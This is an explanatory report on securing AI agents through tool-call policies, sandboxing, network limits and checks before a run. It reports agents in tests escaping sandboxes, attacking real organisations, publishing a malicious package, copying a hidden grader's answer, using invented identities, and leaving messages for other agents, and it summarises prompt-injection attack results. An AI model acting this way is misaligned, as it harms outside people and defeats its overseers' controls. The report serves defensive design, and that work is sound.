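SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent. Its labels record what each tool does, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. For example, one rule blocks an agent that has read unverified outside content from using a moderately or highly sensitive tool to write data or execute something. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows calls that match no rule.

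### What the tests measured

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that contains an attacker's instructions. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests similar attacks in ten other settings. API-Bank measures whether agents use tools correctly when there is no attack.

| System | Attack success, without and with the system | Task completion | Cost |
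|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: Progent | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | About the same as without it | 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo need approval |
| Zhu and colleagues: MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more running time; users confirm 18–60% of requests |
| Ji and colleagues: SEAgent | AgentDojo: 39.14% and 0% | API-Bank: 72.97% without, 68.29% with | About a third more tokens and 1–4 seconds more per task on API-Bank |

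In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects how well the model wrote the policies, not how well the solver protects users. Without later updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. These are good results for tasks with clear goals, but they come mainly from an agent running on GPT-4o, an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks even without Progent, which reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

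SEAgent's results are harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured attacks and task completion on different benchmarks. The rule against acting on unverified content could block many legitimate AgentDojo tasks, and an attack success rate of 0% would not show this. The API-Bank average also obscures a large drop on tasks that need two tools, from 74% to 50%, when SEAgent used the memory component that carries information from one request to the next. Without that component, on a rewritten version of the benchmark, the drop was from 79% to 71%, and SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on the other tasks.

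These attack figures all concern instructions planted by an attacker, whereas no attacker misled the agents in the PocketOS deletion or OpenAI's July incident. An attacker usually wants something unrelated to the user's task, such as a copy of the inbox, so a policy based on the task will exclude it. But a harmful shortcut that an agent finds on its own may look useful for the task, and a model that drafts policies might permit it for the same reason the agent chose it.

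When Progent refuses a call, its default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue. This helps an agent return to the user's work after a blocked attack, but it could also encourage an agent like OpenAI's to look for another way out. Progent can instead end the run or ask the user, which would be safer when the agent has tried to reach production.

Some benchmarks don't involve an attacker. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tests of whether an agent chooses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough. These tests are closer to the incidents of 2026, but they don't measure whether an enforcement layer would have stopped the agent from using the more powerful tool.

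Fixed rules on a tool call's arguments should work whatever the agent's reason for making the call. Rule 1 in the ticket company's policy blocks a production migration whether it resulted from an attack or a wrong guess. But the rules only apply to calls that pass through the enforcement layer. The PocketOS agent contacted the hosting provider directly with a token it had found, so a policy on its database tools alone would not have stopped it.

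### When the right policy is unclear

If the engineer asks the agent to "clean up" the staging database, she might mean deleting test bookings, removing unused tables or correcting badly formatted dates. A policy that permits all three allows more than any one of them needs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can lead Progent to write such overly broad policies. The company could require the agent to ask the engineer which she means before the harness offers any tool that deletes data.

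Even a precise task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the agent can add the booking-fee column by altering the existing table, or by creating a new table and copying the records into it. Each method needs a permission that the other doesn't, so neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope chooses between such sets by cost and does not discuss whether more than one could have the lowest cost. Comparing sets by counting operations also treats every operation as equally dangerous, even though a single one might delete a database.

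A policy can also be too narrow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the policy. Progent's May 2026 version detects such updates, but this helps only if someone reviews them.

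SEAgent wrongly refused two tasks in the rewritten API-Bank tests, about 5% of those that used three or more tools. In both cases the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would have prevented the refusals but would also let text that anyone can edit influence sensitive calls.

If a policy wrongly refuses 1% of necessary calls, a task that needs 50 calls has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong refusal, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. An engineer who keeps having to intervene may replace the policy with one that allows everything, so it is worth testing a policy on ordinary work before relying on it.

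The effect of some tool calls isn't clear from the call itself. An agent that operates a graphical interface may request a click at a screen position that could be "Cancel" on one page and "Delete" on the next. Progent can't write rules for such agents. Shi and colleagues suggest restricting clicks to a region of the screen, but the enforcement layer would still have to identify what was in that region at the time. Where a service offers an API, the agent should use that instead.

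The command line causes the same difficulty, and coding agents use it constantly. The toolkit CapScope runs on gives an agent three tools for reading, writing and editing files, and a fourth for running commands. Each call to a file tool specifies the file it affects, but the command tool can start any program. CapScope recognises simple search commands, but a command that runs the tests also runs whatever code the agent has just written into them. A rule on the command's text can't limit what that code does, so the company needs limits on the machine and at the services the code can contact.

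### Approval by people

Human approval had the best result in Progent's tests. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject an attacker's address. The result is therefore limited evidence of how well someone would review their thirtieth request of the day.

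The case against requiring approval for each call is that people can't keep it up. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude prompts the user to approve every call to a tool server that the user has added, which often leads to decision fatigue. They report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts the user only before riskier actions such as network access. Connections to services such as Gmail need approval once, at the start, and custom agents may never need it. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) notes that agents carry out sequences of actions without any one person explicitly approving each step.

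MiniScope reduces the number of questions by asking about groups of operations. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users still had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. Because the users were also simulated, the experiment shows how often the system would ask but not whether real people would read the questions.

On AgentDojo, Progent needed approval for only 6% of policy updates, but the benchmark's tasks are short. At that rate, an agent that updated its policy 200 times in an afternoon would need 12 approvals. One engineer could manage that for one agent, but if 20,000 agents each needed one 30-second approval, reviewers would spend about 167 hours on them.

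The ticket company can make approval sustainable by requiring it rarely. It should refuse the agent access to production, allow routine work in staging, and ask the engineer only when an action is hard to undo or needs a judgement that the rules don't cover. Restoring the staging backup needs her approval because only she and her colleagues know whether the recent changes matter, and the call should wait until someone answers.

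An approval should also cover only the call that the person has seen. MiniScope and SEAgent offer an "always allow" option, which reduces the number of approval requests but can turn one hurried decision into a permanent permission. The company should leave that option out for calls that can destroy data.

### Approval by a second model

A second model can review calls without fatigue, and it can interpret commands and vague instructions that fixed rules can't. The ticket company might ask it whether a proposed command fits the engineer's request. But the evidence so far gives little reason to let the model make important decisions alone.

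Shi and colleagues found that three models trained to detect injected instructions all missed many attacks and raised many false alarms on AgentDojo. Zhu and colleagues asked general models to choose the smallest set of permissions for a task. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, compared with 20–34% for open models. For tasks involving several applications, using GPT-5 to choose the permissions raised the total time from about 5 seconds to 20.

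Text that misleads the agent can also mislead a reviewing model. IsolateGPT, an older defence, has a central model plan the task and flags calls outside the plan. When Ji and colleagues planted instructions in documents that the central model retrieved, 43–55% of the attacks succeeded. Progent reduces this risk by hiding a tool's output from the model while it decides whether the policy needs an update. The model sees the output only if it then has to draft the update.

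A reviewer needs to see the earlier calls as well as the current one, even when nobody is misleading it. Otherwise it can miss the failures that Pandey and colleagues studied, which came from combining steps that were each permissible on their own.

The ticket company could use a second model for calls that no rule covers and that could at worst damage a staging database. The second model could approve a request to read an unfamiliar table, for instance, and pass anything doubtful to the engineer. It should not be able to overturn a refusal by the fixed rules, so that its mistakes can't give the agent access to production.

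## Isolating the machine and the network

Rules on tool calls can't control code that is already running, so the ticket company also has to choose where the agent's code runs and what it can connect to from there. The model can run elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, describes this setup, with the model's tool actions running in a sandbox. If the harness also runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs neither a connection to the model nor the API key used to pay for it.

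### A process, a container or a virtual machine

Programs get their files, memory and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The usual ways to isolate an agent's code differ mainly in whether the code shares a kernel with anything else.

A restricted process shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. The agent's commands run under a separate account, and the kernel limits which folders they can read or change and which connections they can open. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, calls it mandatory to stop a coding agent from writing outside its workspace or to configuration files anywhere. Programs outside the sandbox often act on configuration files. If the ticket agent could change the settings of the engineer's code editor, the editor might run a command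 the agent had chosen the next time she opened the project.

These restrictions cause almost no delay, and they could have kept the PocketOS agent away from the token it found. They help much less if a program with more privileges than the agent runs alongside it. In one training run, OpenAI told an agent to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, which the interface had no way to set. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights and used them to gain the same rights for itself. It then changed the time, and the training process rewarded the result.

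A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, and can cap its memory and processor time. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it. A careless setting, such as sharing one of the host's system folders with the container, can do the same. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI ran its containers inside virtual machines, and on 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around them.

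A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. Code that takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices to reach the host. Researchers have published ways to escape both containers and virtual machines, so neither guarantees isolation.

A virtual machine's extra kernel takes up memory, and somebody has to build and patch the machine's image. A 30-second startup adds 2.5% to a 20-minute task but makes a two-second test take 16 times as long. Lightweight virtual machines start much faster, but some software won't run in them.

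| Method | What it adds | Main weakness | Cost | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Limits on files and connections | Kernel flaws and more powerful programs on the same machine | Almost no delay, but somebody must maintain the rules | Searching and editing files with the engineer present |
| Container | Separation between jobs | Kernel flaws and careless settings | Fast to start, but needs an image | Many short jobs that deserve similar trust |
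| Virtual machine | A separate kernel | Hypervisor flaws | More memory and a slower start | Running unfamiliar code, or testing a model that can find security flaws |

The ticket company should give the checkout agent a virtual machine because its tests run newly written code and third-party packages. The agent can use containers inside the virtual machine for short test jobs.

The program that grades an agent's work needs a separate machine too. OpenAI asked an agent in training to recreate a software library and let it compare its results with those of a hidden copy of the original. A flaw in the setup let the agent write files into the environment that held the original, and the agent copied the original into its answer. The ticket company should likewise run its final tests on a machine the agent can't write to.

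### Outbound traffic and name lookups

A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host but not outside systems. The company should therefore block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the destinations the task needs. For the checkout repair, these are the staging database, the code repository, the practice payment service and a source of packages. NVIDIA also considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites, because otherwise an intruder could send data out or open a remote command line without needing another flaw.

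Even a short list of approved sites can allow too much. If the company approves a public code-hosting site by name, the agent can download a library from it, but may also be able to open an account, post messages and publish code. A proxy that inspects each request can allow downloads from two named projects and block logins and uploads. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so every program in the sandbox must trust its certificate, and some will fail until an engineer configures them. The proxy should also accept only expected web addresses, since even a download request can carry data out in the address.

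Name lookups can let data out even when the firewall blocks every direct connection. Before connecting to a site, a program requests the site's numerical address from a directory service called a resolver. The resolver may pass the request to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner sees the name in the request and chooses the reply, so information can travel both ways without the program connecting to the site.

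To close this route, the sandbox's resolver should answer only for approved names, from its own records, and the firewall should block access to all other resolvers. If the proxy handles all outside traffic, it can look up the names itself, so the sandbox doesn't need a resolver that can contact the internet.

### Supplying packages without opening a route

The package mirror became a route out of OpenAI's sandboxes because it fetched from the internet at the agents' request. In a safer design, a separate program fetches approved packages, checks their fingerprints and copies them to a read-only store. This program takes no instructions from the sandbox. The sandbox can download from the store but can't upload to it, log in to it or make it contact anything.

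The company could also copy the packages to a read-only disk and attach a copy to each virtual machine, which would remove the need for a server. The agent would then have no package service to exploit, and its installations would leave no traces for other agents to find.

Packages on the disk will go out of date, and sometimes the agent will need one that isn't there. The agent should then be able to stop and ask for the package, so an engineer can add it for the next run. This should be rare for the ticket company, because its repository already lists the packages the checkout code uses. An AI laboratory with thousands of different tasks would find it much harder to predict what its agents need.

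### Tasks that need the internet

Some tests are less realistic without live internet access. A human attacker can look up manuals and download tools, so a model that can't may appear less capable than it is. AISI allowed internet access for this reason in a test that went wrong in July 2026.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with an existing one. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the classifiers that normally block misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

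In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer separate problems than the total suggests.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had limited real-world effects.

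None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The machine's isolation held, but AISI had put almost no limits on the network. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but for cyber tests it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

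The agents had internet access mainly to download tools. AISI could have supplied common tools in advance or limited downloads to named sites. This would have made the test somewhat less realistic, because an attacker can look for an unusual tool partway through and nobody can predict them all. Saved copies of web pages are another option. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system. They may use only a cached service, and only where a particular workflow needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through the service if OpenAI approves the case.

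But removing internet access can also cause trouble if the task still depends on it. Agents whose tasks needed files they could not reach took the first steps towards OpenAI's message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within its intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. A company that cuts off internet access should therefore put the necessary files inside the sandbox.

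Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a stricter default for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires somebody to justify internet access each time. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened its controls and could resume most evaluations.

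Some outside experts think the models with the strongest cyber abilities may need air-gapped test environments, which have no connection to outside networks (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). A laboratory that runs its own models can set up such an environment. A company that rents a model can't isolate the whole system, because the harness has to contact the supplier's servers, but it can still isolate the sandbox where the agent's code runs.

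### Limits the agent cannot change

An agent with administrative rights inside its virtual machine can remove any firewall rule enforced inside that machine. It can bypass some controls without those rights. For example, many programs use a proxy only because of a setting, and a program can ignore that setting and try to connect directly.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating such controls. It comes from a taxonomy of agent sandboxes that appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means the process can ignore the control. At 2, the process can't bypass the control from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces a rule that nobody can undo once it is in place. A score of 4 is for structural limits, such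 as a virtual machine having no network connection.

The ticket company's firewall scores 2 if it runs outside the virtual machine. An agent that found the cloud administrator's password could still reconfigure the firewall, so the company should keep that password and the program that applies the firewall's rules out of reach of every sandbox. OpenAI has added controls to stop agents' workloads, and any service the agents take over, from changing their own network limits.

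Coder's chief executive is partly right to argue that the July intrusion would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. A configuration review could not have identified the unknown flaws that the agents used, but it could have shown that a single flaw in the mirror would be enough to let an agent out.

### Single-use environments

Files, passwords, user accounts and running programs left over from one run can give the next agent access that nobody intended. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't build up in it. The ticket company can build a new virtual machine from a clean image for each run, copy out the agent's code changes, then delete the machine and revoke its credentials. It should send logs to another system while the agent works, so that deleting the machine doesn't destroy them.

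A clean start takes time because the machine has to reload its packages and test records. The company can save time by putting these in the machine's image, but it should build the image from known files. If it instead saves a copy of a machine that an agent has used, every later run may start with what that agent left behind.

Deleting the machine does not remove anything the agent stored elsewhere, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents left in the mirror's cache. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the first agent had left. A single-use machine therefore works best with tight network limits, which reduce the number of places where an agent can leave things.

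### Two layers that fail together

Suppose the ticket company puts a firewall around each sandbox, and a mistake leaves it open in one run in 1,000. Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of runs with an open firewall is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

The company then adds a second firewall, at the edge of its network, that fails equally often. If the failures are independent, the expected number of runs with both firewalls open is

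10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01.

The second firewall therefore makes an open route 1,000 times rarer. Now suppose both firewalls read their rules from the same settings file, and an engineer sometimes saves a version that opens both. Let *N* be the number of runs, *p* the failure rate of each firewall, and *β* the share of its failures that come from this common cause. The expected number of runs with both open is then approximately

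*N* × [*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²].

The first term counts runs in which the shared file opens both firewalls, and the second counts runs in which both fail for separate reasons.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Expected runs with both firewalls open |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 100% | 10 |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the second firewall makes an open route about 10 times rarer instead of 1,000 times rarer. A third firewall using the same file would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from that file. Separate files would help far more, as long as one careless change could not alter both.

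An agent can also get through two firewalls that are both working as intended if both allow traffic from a package mirror that the agent controls. This matters for designs like OpenAI's new one, which has separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster. Those layers are independent only if no service they both trust will forward an agent's requests.

These averages also don't show how failures cluster. A bad settings file may stay in use for weeks and affect every run in that period, so the company could go a year without a failure and then have hundreds. For example, Anthropic's models had an internet connection that went unnoticed for months.

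If the outer firewall blocks a connection that the inner one should have stopped, the inner one has failed, and somebody should investigate before the next run.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In response to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. It says that meeting its new security standards has been very expensive and has delayed its research. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through a previously unknown flaw.

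OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these sandboxes can reach. This second change addresses the July route most directly, because that route ran through the mirror, a shared service.

By November OpenAI had gone further and, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), considered it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It now restricts the model's privileges in a sandbox, uses virtual machines to separate the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack these boundaries. The findings included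 escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Agents had already crossed the same kinds of boundary in July, so these results are a good reason not to rely on any single boundary.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. After its July review, it moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It had begun other changes in April, before it knew of the incidents. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and required services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

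This effort did not cover evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July occurred in a contractor's environment, so blocking traffic in Anthropic's own clusters did not prevent them. A company that sends an agent to a contractor for testing needs to set limits in the contractor's environment too.

Anthropic also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find several sandbox configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This suggests that configuration errors are more common than escapes, at least at Anthropic, although its automated search could have missed some cases. The ticket company should fix such errors before it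 spends much on an unusual sandbox.

### Australian and British guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and what could go wrong. For riskier uses, they should run the agent in a robust sandbox and, where possible, deny network connections by default. They can then allow necessary connections through a list of approved destinations or a service-aware proxy. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent's code, the supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model separate where possible.

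ASD's November guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of a model's cyber abilities. Its key actions include limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and testing emergency shutdown procedures. Operators must also be able to isolate systems. The NCSC similarly wants organisations to be able to cut an agent off immediately from the network and from the servers that run the model. This requires a switch outside the agent's control.

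The laboratories have set firmer network rules than the NCSC for their riskiest work. The NCSC's "where possible" lets an organisation keep a connection it finds useful, whereas OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from the internet altogether and Anthropic allows its partners exceptions only case by case. The NCSC's wording suits the wide range of organisations it advises, many of which use agents for work that has to be online. The NCSC's first step, deciding how much autonomy an agent needs, is less useful to a laboratory that wants to measure the most a model can do. For the ticket company it is the easiest measure available, because an agent that only proposes a code change needs far fewer connections than one that also installs packages and runs the tests.

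Like ASD, the NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, but gives more weight to the model's alignment and to system-level controls once it releases the model for wider use. The ticket company uses a released model, but that is a weak reason to isolate its agent less, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also ran on a released model.

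## Stating the limits to the agent and testing them before the run

A firewall works whether or not the agent knows about it. But an agent plans its actions around its prompt, and the people who write the prompt can be wrong about the environment. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the company had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did.

### Three incidents in a contractor's environment

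All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and get it by any method it can find. Irregular supplied the environment. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the model in its prompts that the environment was a simulation, and had set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

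In one exercise, Irregular invented a target company whose name was also a working internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, the most serious harm Anthropic found. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the systems as real in all four runs, but it carried on each time. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

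In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found that the simulated company's setup instructions for new programmers included installing a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the simulated company to install it. To open a PyPI account, the model needed an email address, and to get the email address it needed a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider it could use.

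The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in that run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

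In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target. After scanning thousands of others, it used well-known techniques to break into one company's web application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to, though not as soon as Anthropic would have liked.

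Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its report. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What Irregular and its other customers reported

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with the shared company name. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but they missed this domain because it was little known. In one run, a model also went to a different site with a similar name and found credentials that somebody had posted publicly.

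Irregular says the model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and Anthropic says its prompt did not limit where to look. These accounts are compatible because the addresses gave the model a place to start but did not rule out looking elsewhere if it had trouble there.

Irregular says the shared name affected a few of its customers, which it does not identify. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI has disclosed its own case at Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also been told it had no internet access, and it exploited a basic flaw in a real website that it took for part of the simulation. According to onyxdigital's *evaluations never sealed*, Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems and altered them after a misconfiguration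 in an evaluation environment. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* notes that Google's Gemini models had also targeted companies in security tests before the October tests described below.

Anthropic's three incidents came from three different exercises, all of which had an internet connection that the prompt had ruled out. Because the exercises differed, the shared name explains only one of the incidents, although Irregular treats the later disclosures as the same underlying issue and traces it to a single exercise.

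### Claims and instructions

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The wording makes little difference if the connection is closed, but it matters a great deal if somebody has left it open, since the instruction would still apply.

An agent that believes it has no internet access can conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. Because its task is to attack the simulation, it can then conclude that it may attack the website. The only error in this reasoning is the initial belief. If the agent has instead been told not to access the internet, reaching a website is a reason to stop.

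The instruction still has a loophole. An agent that is convinced a website is simulated may decide that visiting it doesn't count as accessing the internet. It is safer to list the addresses the agent may contact and forbid all others, whether they seem real or not. The agent can then follow the instruction without working out what is real.

A false claim also makes later evidence less persuasive. Suppose the prompt leaves an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and it then notices something twice as likely on the real internet. The odds fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1, so the agent should still be 98% sure. Even five independent clues of that strength would leave it 76% sure. Designers of these exercises include realistic details, so realism alone is a weak clue. Models may not weigh evidence this carefully; Mythos 5, for example, counted the correct year as evidence for a simulation.

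True claims are still useful in a prompt. For example, the ticket company's agent will work better if it knows that staging uses a practice version of the payment service. But the engineer should check each claim before including it, and shouldn't use a claim in place of a limit.

### Confirm that closed routes are closed

The checks before a run start with the network, because some later checks are dangerous if an earlier one has failed. Anthropic wants its partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed as intended.

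The ticket company should test its network from inside the agent's virtual machine, with the agent's credentials, because different rules may apply to an engineer's laptop. A tester can set up a server outside the company's network and try to reach it by name, by IP address, through the proxy and through the package store. She should also try to log in to production with the staging account. All these attempts should fail. The outside server's log should also be empty, since a request can get out even if no reply comes back.

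She should then try the permitted destinations. If those fail too, the earlier failures may only mean that the machine's network connection is broken.

These tests are necessary even if earlier runs went well. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A single attempt to connect from inside the sandbox could have revealed the open route.

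If a contractor runs the test, both companies need to know the intended setup. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some realistic tests, so a customer can't assume that Irregular's environments are sealed. Irregular plans to document the setup of each exercise and agree on it with the customer. The customer should still run its own test of the connection, because the agreed document could be wrong.

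### Let the model probe the sandbox

Once the network is closed, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access, because with an open connection the test could cause the incident it is meant to prevent. People supervise the model closely, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one.

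The tester should use the model that will do the work, since a weaker one may miss a flaw. She should also rebuild the environment after the test, because the model may have created accounts or changed files while looking for a way out.

A probe that finds nothing is only limited evidence. If *n* independent escape attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 escapes in 10,000 attempts. Most ordinary runs won't involve an escape attempt, so the number of escapes in 10,000 runs should be lower. Anthropic recommends probing at length before an evaluation of hundreds or thousands of runs.

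The ticket company may find this check hard to carry out in full, because a public model's safeguards may stop it from attacking the sandbox. The company can still ask the model to review the configuration, and it can hire a security tester to attempt the escape.

### Replace names that exist in the world

Irregular checked its invented company name when it designed the exercise. It now says testers should recheck names before every run, because people register new domains all the time.

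In the PyPI incident, nobody owned the package name in the setup instructions, so the model was able to claim it. A tester therefore has to look both for names that already exist and for names that someone could register during the run.

Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", so nobody can register a domain that uses them. These endings are the simplest solution, but they reveal that the target is fictional, which could affect how a model behaves in an evaluation. If the name has to look real, the tester can register the domain and keep it for as long as the exercise is in use. The sandbox's own store can supply every package the exercise mentions, so that no request goes to a public registry.

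The ticket company should also put its invented customers' email addresses on a domain it owns. If staging sends text messages, the company should take the same care with the customers' phone numbers.

### Confirm that the task can be solved

In five of the six runs that Anthropic reported, the model looked for other targets after it had trouble reaching the intended one. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved in principle.

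The best figures on this come from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks. These tasks made up only 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

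This does not show that impossibility alone was responsible. Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but very hard, and a hard task keeps an agent working longer. OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning tokens, and so more room to keep working, were more likely to join the message board. Either way, it makes sense to check that a task is possible and to limit how long an agent can spend on it.

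For an evaluation, the tester can run a known solution in the same environment the agent will use. This also reveals missing files and targets that have gone offline. An engineer fixing a real fault has no known solution to run, but she can check that the agent has what it needs to find one. At the ticket company, she can confirm that the double charge also occurs in staging, that the practice payment service is running and that the agent can read all the code involved. She should also tell the agent that it may stop without a solution.

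### An impossible task aimed at a live website

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. The agents had to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The prompt repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The safeguards in Google's API were on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

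On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator passwords and private evaluation logs. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents in the test at 80.) Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours it had received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory found out when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

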